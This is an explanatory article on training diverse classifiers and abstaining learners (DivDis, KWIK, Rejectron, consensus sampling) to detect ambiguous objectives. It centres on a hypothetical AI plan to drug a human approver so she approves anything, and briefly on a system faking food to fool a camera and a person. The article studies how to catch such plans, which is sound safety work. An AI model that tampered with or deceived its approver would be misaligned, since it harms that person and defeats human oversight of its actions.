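# Training diverse classifiers to detect an ambiguous objective, and whether they would catch a plan that alters its approver

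## What a record of approvals leaves undecided

Engineers usually train a single classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on examples that people have labelled. Often several rules fit those examples equally well but give different answers on new kinds of input. A diverse-hypothesis method looks for these ambiguities by training many classifiers on the same labels, pushing them to disagree on other inputs, and sending the inputs they disagree on to a person. Most of the experiments use images and text. The problem also matters for AI safety, because developers train AI systems on human verdicts about proposed actions, and an action can change the person who gives the verdict.

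### Two rules for one log

Suppose an AI system proposes plans to a company, and one employee, the approver, approves or rejects each one. After a year the log holds ten thousand plans with her verdicts. She understood every plan and stood by her verdicts afterwards, and she would still have stood by her rejections if those plans had gone ahead. No plan in the log changed her in any way. The company now wants a classifier that predicts whether a new plan counts as approved.

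Two rules fit this log without error. The *endorsement rule* counts a plan as approved if the approver, as she is now and properly informed, endorses it. The *role-holder rule* counts a plan as approved if whoever holds the approver's role says yes afterwards.

| Plan | In the log? | Endorsement rule | Role-holder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the archive to a cheaper data centre | Yes, approved | Approved | Approved |
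| Delete the archive to save its cost | Yes, rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Drug the approver's coffee so that she agrees to anything, then delete the archive | No | Rejected | Approved |

Each of these rules is a hypothesis, meaning that it assigns a label to every input. In practice a hypothesis is usually a trained classifier. The source data are the labelled examples, here the log. The target data are unlabelled inputs from new situations, here the plans that the system will propose next year. An objective is underspecified, or ambiguous, when its source data fit several hypotheses that give different answers on new inputs. A split is an input on which the trained classifiers give different answers. The two rules differ on the coffee plan, but it is a split only if training has produced a classifier that follows each rule.

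Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, the paper that introduced a method called DivDis, give the idea a formal shape. Write L(f) for the expected error of hypothesis f on fresh inputs from the same distribution as the source data. The ε-optimal set is then

F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε },

that is, every hypothesis that performs about as well as anyone could ask on more data of the familiar kind. Both rules for the log have an error of zero, so both belong to the set however small ε is. The error rates of two hypotheses f and g can differ by no more than the share of source inputs on which they disagree:

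|L(f) − L(g)| ≤ P_source( f(x) ≠ g(x) ).

The endorsement rule and the role-holder rule agree on every entry in the log, so neither a held-out test drawn from it nor ten thousand more entries of the same sort can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires information about the kind of plan that is missing from the log.

### The tank fable

In an old machine learning story about this problem, an army trains a neural network to find enemy tanks in photographs of a forest. The network does very well, but it has learned to recognise sunny weather instead of tanks, because the photographer took all the pictures with tanks on sunny days and all the pictures without them on cloudy days.

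The tank story is almost certainly a fable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In some, the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it separates tanks from empty woods. The clue it relies on may be the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began as a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The 1992 version, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, already calls it a "legend". There are, however, documented cases of the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and then it does worse on the untreated patients whom doctors most need it to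 find.

In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the fable to state a research problem. He wrote that a person looking at the tank photographs might see several concepts they could be meant to illustrate, and might ask which one was intended. He wanted a learning algorithm that does the same.

Yudkowsky explained why computer scientists' existing methods for having a learner question a person may not be enough. Such a learner typically settles on a concept and then queries the user about cases near its boundary. In the tank case, brightness is the simplest concept, so the learner would probably pick it up first. It would then show the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The user, not knowing what the learner is doing, would answer "not tanks" each time, and the learner would narrow its concept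 to very sunny pictures. The answers are all correct, but they only sharpen the boundary of the wrong concept, which is a different task from noticing that a second plausible concept also fits the data.

The difference matters even more for the approval log. A learner that has learned the role-holder rule will query plans whose later approval is uncertain, such as a moderately expensive software purchase. It has little reason to query the coffee plan, because the drug makes approval almost certain. The more reliably a plan tampers with the approver, the weaker the grounds for such a learner to query it.

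Yudkowsky listed some approaches but didn't work any of them out. One was to draw a narrower boundary around the positive examples. Another was to block the concept already learned, train again, and see whether a substantially different one also fits. Diverse-hypothesis methods later did roughly this.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that this was the hard part. In a comment on Arbital, the wiki that hosted the page, he argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two competing classifications, so the real question is whether the system is motivated to ask. A reply in the same thread pointed out that a designer who relies on induction to teach a system what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot assume that the system has already solved the problem. The reply seems right for the approval log, because the company hopes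 the classifier will learn from it, among other things, what the approver is and what would count as no longer being her.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and two MIRI colleagues, 2016) describes a case close to the approval one, in which a system is trained to put food in a room. A camera and a scale supply the readings, and a person presses a button whenever food is there. The system might have some way of making an object that weighs the right amount and looks, to both the camera and the person, much like a sandwich. The training data do not distinguish that strategy from delivering real food. The coffee plan involves the same kind of gap in the data, though there the system changes the judge rather than fooling her.

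### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The tank story is a fable and the sandwich a thought experiment, so neither shows how often ordinary training leaves such gaps. The best-known evidence on that point is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which set out to explain why models that pass their tests fail in use. It describes a failure in which a model that follows the right rule may score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favours it, so arbitrary choices determine which model comes out. This differs from a common explanation at the time, that the training data reward the wrong rule and the best-scoring model therefore has to rely on a spurious clue.

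Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and D fit those counts equally well, yet some of them predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

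For larger models the researchers could not write down the competing solutions, so they sampled them by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The researchers then ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so for most purposes they were interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test gave little indication of its score on the corrupted images.

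The copies also disagreed far more often on unfamiliar photographs. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ImageNet test images and about 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Part of that rise comes from low accuracy, since the copies were right on only about a quarter of the ObjectNet images, and classifiers that are usually wrong will often be wrong in different ways when there are many categories to choose from. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy on ObjectNet varied more between copies than randomly scattered errors would produce (p = 0.002), so some of the difference is systematic. But this doesn't show that the copies had learned different concepts of the kind a person would recognise, such as "tank" and "sunny day".

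D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the random seed does not explore all the solutions that fit the training data. A simple detector that trains the approval classifier ten times with ten seeds, and looks for plans on which the copies disagree, could therefore miss plans that the record of approvals leaves undecided.

### Why independent training repeats a shortcut

The problem with that simple detector is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure this bias. They defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and six if the two classes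 alternate in seven bands.

In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. Lee and colleagues use the term "complete correlation" when two features always occur together in the source data, as the approver's endorsement and the later yes do in the log. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on these pairs. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change the predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. None of the four networks used the photographs when the digits were present, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

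They then tried ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained networks. The test data had one simple feature that was noise for half the examples, so a network relying on it alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. The remaining features had seven bands and predicted the label perfectly. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the simple feature and all misclassified the same inputs.

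When Shah and colleagues instead made all the features equally simple, networks with different random starts relied on different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20% respectively. This may also explain why D'Amour and colleagues got variety from random seeds alone. Chance decides which rule a network learns when several are similarly simple, but when one is much simpler than the rest, every copy is likely to learn that one.

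It is hard to say on which side of this line the approval log falls. The role-holder rule requires a forecast of one observable event, while the endorsement rule requires a judgment about what a person would think if she were well informed and the plan had not affected her. The role-holder rule looks simpler, but that is an intuition rather than a measurement. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a "feature". The paper supplies a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from a model that reads plans. A real classifier might also learn neither rule and rely on something cruder, such as the cost of the plan.

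If the role-holder rule is the easier one to learn, though, ten independently trained classifiers could all pass the coffee plan with high confidence, and their agreement would be about as much evidence as one classifier's approval. Shah and colleagues give a similar warning about methods that try to recognise unfamiliar inputs from a network's outputs, because those outputs don't reveal changes in a feature the network ignores.

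Later researchers therefore made models differ deliberately rather than by chance. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a set of models together and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input, which forced them to fit the data in different ways. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to disagree on unlabelled target data. Neither technique determines which model is right where they disagree. Teney and colleagues state that generalising beyond the training distribution requires information that more examples of the same kind cannot provide.

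### What a detector would have to do

The company with the approval log needs to know whether diverse classifiers, given only a description of a plan that would alter the approver, would disagree about it before anyone carries it out. It also needs to know whether they would disagree because some match her present informed judgement while others match the approval she would give after being altered.

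The timing matters because, when the classifiers disagree, the remedy is to ask the approver what she meant. If the company asks after she has drunk the coffee, she will say the plan was fine, even if she would have rejected it before.

The reason classifiers disagree matters because many accidental differences between them could also cause disagreement. What happens to the approver is only one of many things the log leaves undecided. For example, it may contain no plans that are written in Portuguese or that mention coffee. Classifiers that disagree about the word "coffee" would flag the plan in the table, but they would also flag a proposal to buy a new coffee machine and let through a plan that puts the same drug in her tea.

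## Learners that answer only when all remaining hypotheses agree

An ideal detector of ambiguity would keep every hypothesis that fits the approval log and would label a new plan only when they all agree. Learning theorists call the set of remaining hypotheses the version space. If this set includes the intended rule, a unanimous answer must be correct, because the intended rule gives that answer too. Nobody can list every neural network that fits ten thousand plans, so neural methods train a handful of classifiers as a substitute for the full set. Exact methods work only for much simpler classes of hypotheses, but for those there are proofs of what unanimity guarantees and how many questions the learner must ask.

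The idea of using disagreement to choose questions goes back at least to 1992, when *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky) proposed training several learners on the same data and asking next about the input they disagree on most. In the two toy problems the paper analysed, the error fell exponentially with the number of questions.

### The "knows what it knows" framework

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined KWIK learning, a stricter kind of learning in which the learner may decline to answer but may not be wrong. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input the learner either predicts the label or outputs "don't know", and after a "don't know" it receives the true label. Except for a small probability δ of failure over the whole run, all its predictions must be accurate to within ε. The number of "don't know" outputs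 must also stay below a fixed bound, ideally one that is polynomial in the size of the problem. The framework assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class H.

Most guarantees in machine learning hold only when new inputs resemble old ones, so they don't cover a plan to drug the approver, which resembles nothing in the log. The guarantees of KWIK learning don't require new inputs to resemble old ones.

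For a finite class and labels without noise, Li and colleagues give a simple enumeration algorithm. It starts with the version space Ĥ equal to H. For each input x it collects the labels that the remaining hypotheses give:

L̂ = { h(x) : h ∈ Ĥ }.

If L̂ contains a single label, the algorithm predicts it. If L̂ contains two or more, the algorithm outputs "don't know", receives the true label y, and keeps only the hypotheses for which h(x) = y. At least one hypothesis gave a different label, so each "don't know" removes at least one. The true hypothesis always remains, so the algorithm outputs "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

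In the paper's example, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "don't know" at most 379 times.

### Eight rules for the approval log

A small class of rules shows how this would work for approvals. Suppose every rule in the class counts a plan as approved if whoever holds the approver's role says yes afterwards and the plan also meets each requirement on a list. The list can contain any of three requirements:

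- U: the plan leaves the approver unaltered.
- C: the plan costs less than a million dollars.
- D: the plan keeps customer data in the country.

The three requirements give eight possible lists, from the empty list to the list of all three. The empty list gives the role-holder rule, and the list {U} comes closest to the endorsement rule. Every plan in the log meets all three requirements, so all eight rules fit the log. The system then proposes three new plans, and the learner asks the approver about each one before anyone carries it out.

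| New plan | Breaks | Rules for "approved" | Rules for "rejected" | Her answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug her coffee, then delete the archive | U | 4 | 4 | Rejected | 4 |
| Build a second archive for two million dollars | C | 2 | 2 | Approved | 2 |
| Move customer records to a data centre abroad | D | 1 | 1 | Approved | 1 |

After three questions, only {U} remains, and the learner can classify every later plan without asking. It needed few questions because each answer ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses.

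The plans could arrive in a much worse order. Suppose the approver insists on all three requirements, and the system first proposes a plan that breaks all of them, then three plans that break two each, then three that break one each. Her first rejection rules out only the empty list, and each later rejection rules out exactly one more list, so the learner asks seven questions, the maximum under the bound. With n requirements, the same order leads to 2ⁿ − 1 questions, which is 1,023 for ten requirements and more than a million for twenty.

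Li and colleagues use conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions at once, to show how often a learner may have to say "don't know" to avoid all mistakes. They compare KWIK learning with the older mistake-bound model, in which the learner must always predict and researchers count its errors. A mistake-bound learner can learn a conjunction of n yes-or-no variables with at most n + 1 errors by guessing "false" whenever it is unsure. A KWIK learner cannot guess and has to collect the negative examples one by one, so the number of "don't know" outputs it needs may grow at least as fast as 2^(n/2). Guessing "rejected" has some appeal for an approval system, since wrongly refusing a plan usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one.

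### MIRI's research problem and unanimous prediction

The first of the eight topics in MIRI's 2016 agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, is "inductive ambiguity identification", or detecting ambiguous training data. MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *New paper* (2016), grouped this topic with two others about act-based agents, hypothetical systems that act on their users' short-term preferences.

The agenda sought guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, which most existing tools do not provide. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which is not enough when a single error could be disastrous. Bayesian classifiers can represent uncertainty about whether brightness matters, but only if they have a variable for it. KWIK came closer. If a KWIK learner has one hypothesis about tank type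 and another about brightness, and its training photographs show Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud, it outputs "don't know" on a bright photograph of an American tank. Unlike the learner in Yudkowsky's example, it requests a label for the case that separates the two concepts.

Taylor and colleagues also explained why KWIK was not yet a solution. Researchers had efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. The guarantee also fails if no hypothesis in the class is correct. An "agnostic" variant relaxes that assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear functions.

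*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies unanimity to translating questions about American geography into database queries. The program answers only when every mapping consistent with the training examples gives the same output. If the family of mappings it considers contains the true one, every answer is correct, and no method with the same guarantee could answer more questions from the same examples. The training examples do not show which word corresponds to which symbol in the query, and the program does not need to work that out. Given the translations of "area of Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "cities in Iowa", it obtains the translation of "area of Ohio" by adding the first two and subtracting the third.

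Khani and colleagues proved that checking two of the infinitely many consistent mappings is enough to tell whether they all agree on an input. In their version of the problem, the consistent mappings form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also consistent, and each prediction is a linear function of the mapping. If any two mappings in this set disagree on an input, then a mapping from the interior and a random neighbour of it will disagree on that input with probability 1. Neural networks do not have this structure, so agreement between two of them proves very little about the rest, as with the ensembles that Shah and colleagues trained.

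On GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions, the program trained on 600 and produced complete queries for 59% of the remaining 280, without an error. The best ordinary system at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, but no guarantee against errors. It is encouraging that the program made no errors even though real language violates its assumptions, but this is a result on a single small dataset.

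A version trained on the approval log would abstain on the coffee plan if drugging never appears in the log. It would also abstain on a plan to buy a printer if printers never appear there, because under the linear method any new word puts an input outside the combinations of old examples.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, made abstention less sweeping by letting the learner see a batch of the new inputs, without labels, before it decides where to abstain. Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may choose. It works as follows:

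1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples, and let the accepted region S contain every possible input.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, remove from S every input on which they differ and return to step 2.
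4. Otherwise stop. Predict with h inside S and abstain outside it.

The search in step 2 needs only ordinary training on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled by h, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on one training example therefore adds more errors than disagreeing with h on the whole test batch could remove. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

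If the true rule f is in the class, f fits the training examples perfectly. Whenever h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, step 2 could select f, so the algorithm cannot stop. When it stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. Rejectron also never removes a training example, so it should rarely reject a new input from P.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that Rejectron accepts and misclassifies, and the share of fresh inputs from P that it rejects, are each at most

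ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For a class with d = 10, ten thousand logged plans and δ = 0.05, this is about 17%. That is a weak guarantee for a company that wants to catch one dangerous plan. Suppose h follows the role-holder rule and five of the ten thousand new plans drug the approver. The endorsement rule fits the log and disagrees with h on those five, but five is far below the threshold, so Rejectron may stop without removing them. Lowering ε to one in ten thousand would make the algorithm keep searching, but would make the bound on how many familiar plans it rejects useless. The enumeration algorithm treats each plan separately and would query the coffee plan even if it appeared only once.

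Rejectron's guarantee sets no fixed limit on how many new inputs it rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on the test distribution Q is at most the rate on the training distribution P plus the total variation distance between them, which measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the algorithm may reject everything. They argue that no method could avoid this, since rejecting most new inputs is sometimes right. An approval system built this way could satisfy the theorem and still send every unfamiliar plan to the approver.

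### Streams, sequences of actions and generated outputs

A company may receive next year's plans one at a time rather than in a batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary inserts unusual ones. The learner predicts or abstains on each input, then receives the correct label. They count its wrong predictions and its abstentions on ordinary inputs, but not its abstentions on inserted ones. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, that count grows only as d² log T over T rounds. KWIK has no comparable bound for many of the same classes, because it counts every abstention.

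*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to sequences of actions. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns a policy from an expert's demonstrations and selects a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit the same demonstrations. It compares the policy with the validators at each step and stops at the first disagreement. In a long plan, it could stop before the step that drugs the approver. The method also needs recordings of the expert working under the new conditions, but these don't have to show which actions the expert took.

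*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to generative models. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, its consensus sampling algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no candidate in R rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

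The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models' outputs overlap. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 12% after 20 rounds. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, with one source in three hiding a credit card number in its pictures. The sampler never returned such a picture, and by four rounds it no longer abstained. They call the test a sanity check because their hostile source was deliberately simple. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can weaken the method sharply, and proposes a version that never abstains. For approvals, that version would remove the step where the system could ask a person.

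Consensus sampling assumes that enough of the models are safe, instead of assuming that the true rule is in the class. If all the models learned the role-holder rule from the same log, they could all give the coffee plan a high probability, and the sampler could return it.

### If the approver's rule is not in the class

The assumption that the true rule is in the class already fails in the eight-rule example. Suppose the system proposes a training course that will change how the approver judges security risks, and she would gladly endorse it now. The surviving rule {U} rejects the course because it alters her, so the learner gives a wrong answer with no warning. In this case, the company loses a useful course.

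The class is more dangerous if it leaves out requirement U, perhaps because the description of each plan gives its cost and the location of the data but not what happens to the approver. The four remaining rules all count the coffee plan as approved, so the learner passes it without a question. The enumeration algorithm can detect that its class is wrong if labels eliminate every hypothesis, but it receives a label only after answering "don't know", so it never gets one for the coffee plan.

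*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, without labels on the new inputs, a learner's error on them must depend on how well a single rule in the class can fit both the old labels and the new ones. The error bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore includes the best rule's error on both the old and new data. If that rule gets every approver-altering plan wrong, neither result guarantees that the learner will catch them.

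Language models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined groups of models that discuss medical questions until they reach a consensus. On the MedQA question set, the level of final agreement separated correct from incorrect consensus with a score of 0.512, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how the consensus formed scored 0.696. These models are not a version space, so the result does not contradict the theorems, but it shows that agreement can be weak evidence of correctness when nobody has established that at least one of the models is right.

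If the hypothesis class contains every possible function, the learner abstains on everything outside the log, including the printer, because some functions that fit the log label a new plan "approved" and others label it "rejected". Enlarging the class therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Unanimity is useful only when the class is large enough to contain the approver's rule but restricted enough to exclude most arbitrary functions, and someone has to choose that restriction without knowing the rule.

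### If a label is wrong

The labels in the log are correct, but the approver may answer the learner's new questions incorrectly. If she misreads the summary of the coffee plan and says "approved", the enumeration algorithm deletes all four rules that contain U. None of the remaining rules depends on whether a plan alters her, so the learner will never again ask about a plan because it involves drugging. The same thing happens if she is asked after the drug has taken effect.

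Khani and colleagues handle errors by assuming a maximum number of mistakes and keeping every hypothesis that contradicts no more than that many labels. In the eight-rule example, allowing for one mistake doubles the learner's questions from three to six, because the approver has to answer two about each requirement. Random variation in her judgement takes more answers to handle. Under Li and colleagues' bound, estimating how often she would approve a given plan, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, can take 738 independent verdicts on that plan. Allowing for occasional mistakes doesn't help if she misunderstands every plan of a certain kind, because she will give the same wrong answer each time she is asked.

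## DivDis: training heads to give independent answers on unlabelled data

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", replaces the full version space with a few classifiers and trains them to give different answers on new inputs. Lee and colleagues released the paper in February 2022 with the subtitle "Learning From Underspecified Data", then presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023 with the subtitle "Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Disagreement". The later subtitle fits the experiments better, because they measure a classifier's accuracy on new data, not its ability to detect ambiguity.

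In the paper's running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would label every photograph correctly. They would give different answers for a cow in the desert, so a person who labels one such picture shows which classifier she meant.

### Comparing rules by their answers on a pool

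For a neural network, the ε-optimal set of rules that do well on familiar data is infinite. Lee and colleagues make it manageable by comparing the rules only on an unlabelled pool of target inputs, D = {x₁, …, xₙ}. Two rules f and g from the set count as equivalent if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in D.

The groups of equivalent rules form what the paper calls the Dε-optimal set. With two possible labels, there are at most 2ⁿ groups, however many rules the network can represent.

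The ambiguities DivDis can find therefore depend on the pool. The animal rule and the background rule fall into different groups if the pool includes cows in the desert, but into the same group if it contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, in which case training doesn't reward the heads for learning both. Likewise, the company with the approval log would need something like the coffee plan in its pool before training would reward the heads for separating the endorsement rule from the role-holder rule.

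### The three-part loss

DivDis uses one network with a shared body, which turns an input into a list of features, and several output layers, or heads. Each head reads the same features and acts as a separate classifier. At every training step, the program takes a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the pool, and adjusts the network to reduce

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

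The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third terms. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one, mainly because the network has to process two batches.

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is low when a head gives high probability to the correct labels of the source examples, so minimising it keeps every head accurate on familiar data.

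The second term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the pool, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b. Here p(a, b) is the share of the pool on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. Suppose both heads answer "cow" on half the pool.

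| How the heads behave | Both "cow" | Both "camel" | "Cow", then "camel" | "Camel", then "cow" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always disagree | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |

When the heads always agree, each of the two possible pairs of answers contributes ½ · ln(½ ÷ ¼), and these add up to ln 2. The sum is the same when they always disagree, because one head's answer still determines the other's. When they are independent, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0.

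The third term, L_reg, prevents a head from becoming independent of the others by giving the same answer on every input. A head that answers "cow" on the whole pool has zero mutual information with any other head, since its answers give no information about the other head's. L_reg is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the head's label frequencies on the pool to the frequencies the developer expects. If the developer expects half cows and half camels, the penalty for a head that always answers "cow" is ln 2.

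The developer can take the expected frequencies from the source labels if the target data is likely to have a similar balance. That may be a poor guess for approvals, because an approver who accepts most ordinary plans might reject nearly every plan that alters her. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional. Removing it lowered accuracy on their hardest groups of bird pictures from 82.4% to 77.5%, but made almost no difference on some other tasks.

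Heads can also reduce the loss by giving uncertain answers. The program computes the shares in the formula from the heads' probabilities, so two heads that give 50% to each label on every pool input have zero mutual information. If the developer expects balanced labels, the third term is zero too. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) criticises DivDis for having no term that favours confident answers.

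### Why independence rather than opposition

Training the second head to contradict the first would not ensure that it learns different features, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a classifier can contradict another on every target input while relying on exactly the same features. In the cow example, both heads could rely on the sand, with one answering "camel" and the other "cow" for every desert picture, and neither would have learned anything about the animals. The mutual information penalty is as high for this arrangement as for complete agreement. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) nevertheless introduced D-BAT, which trains classifiers to disagree outright.

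For two balanced heads that disagree on a share r of the pool, the formula becomes

L_MI = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r),

which is zero only when r is one half. DivDis therefore works best when the candidate rules really do differ on about half of the pool, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed.

Independent answers do not guarantee that the heads have learned sensible concepts either. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for a pool of n inputs, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the source data, and of which any two agree on at most half the pool, even though none does better than chance on the true labels. When DivDis finds an animal head and a background head, it does so because the network learns animals and backgrounds more readily than arbitrary patterns. That tendency depends on the network's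 design and earlier training. When Benoit and colleagues compared pretrained image networks, the second-best was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best, and one network that scores well on ordinary photographs failed completely with DivDis on both of their datasets.

### Choosing a head

After training, someone has to pick a head using information that is in neither the source labels nor the unlabelled pool. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

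In active querying, the program scores each pool input by the total difference between the heads' outputs,

Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|,

and asks a person to label the m inputs with the highest scores. It keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the cow example, cows in the desert and camels on grass should come out on top.

In random querying, the person labels a random sample of the pool instead. She can do so before training, but she will spend many of her labels on inputs where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that

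m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads and δ = 0.05, that comes to 36 labels for a difference of 50 percentage points and 877 for a difference of 10.

If two heads differ on only one plan in a thousand, the approver would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen plans to have a 95% chance of seeing one where they differ. Active querying would show her such a plan first. If one head had learned the endorsement rule and the other the role-holder rule, a single answer about the coffee plan could be enough to choose between them.

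The third way needs no labels from the target data. It uses Grad-CAM, a visualisation technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. Both heads will classify a cow on grass as a cow, but Grad-CAM may highlight the animal for one head and the grass for the other, so a person can tell which head is using the right part of the image. If a dataset already has outlines of the objects in its images, a program could compare them with the highlighted areas instead.

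Once it has selected a head, DivDis uses that head alone for every later input and, unlike a KWIK learner, never answers "don't know".

### Tests with a planted ambiguity

Lee and colleagues began with points in a square. The labelled points lay only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so a classifier could separate the classes by left and right or by top and bottom. The unlabelled points covered all four quarters. Two heads learned similar boundaries for roughly the first hundred training steps, then diverged until they relied on different directions.

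DivDis trained 20 heads, each restricted to a straight boundary, and together the boundaries spanned the range of lines that fit the labelled points. This is the closest DivDis comes to covering a whole version space, but the problem is easy because the lines differ mainly in their angle. Benoit and colleagues found no comparable benefit on photographs. On a bird dataset, the best head's accuracy stayed between 48% and 52% as they raised the number of heads from two to five, and performance fell as they added many more, up to 64.

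That dataset comes from Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The original training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 show a bird on the "wrong" background. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 to make Waterbirds-CC (complete correlation), in which the background predicts every training label. The pool still contained all four combinations of bird and background. They scored each method by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever combination it handles worst.

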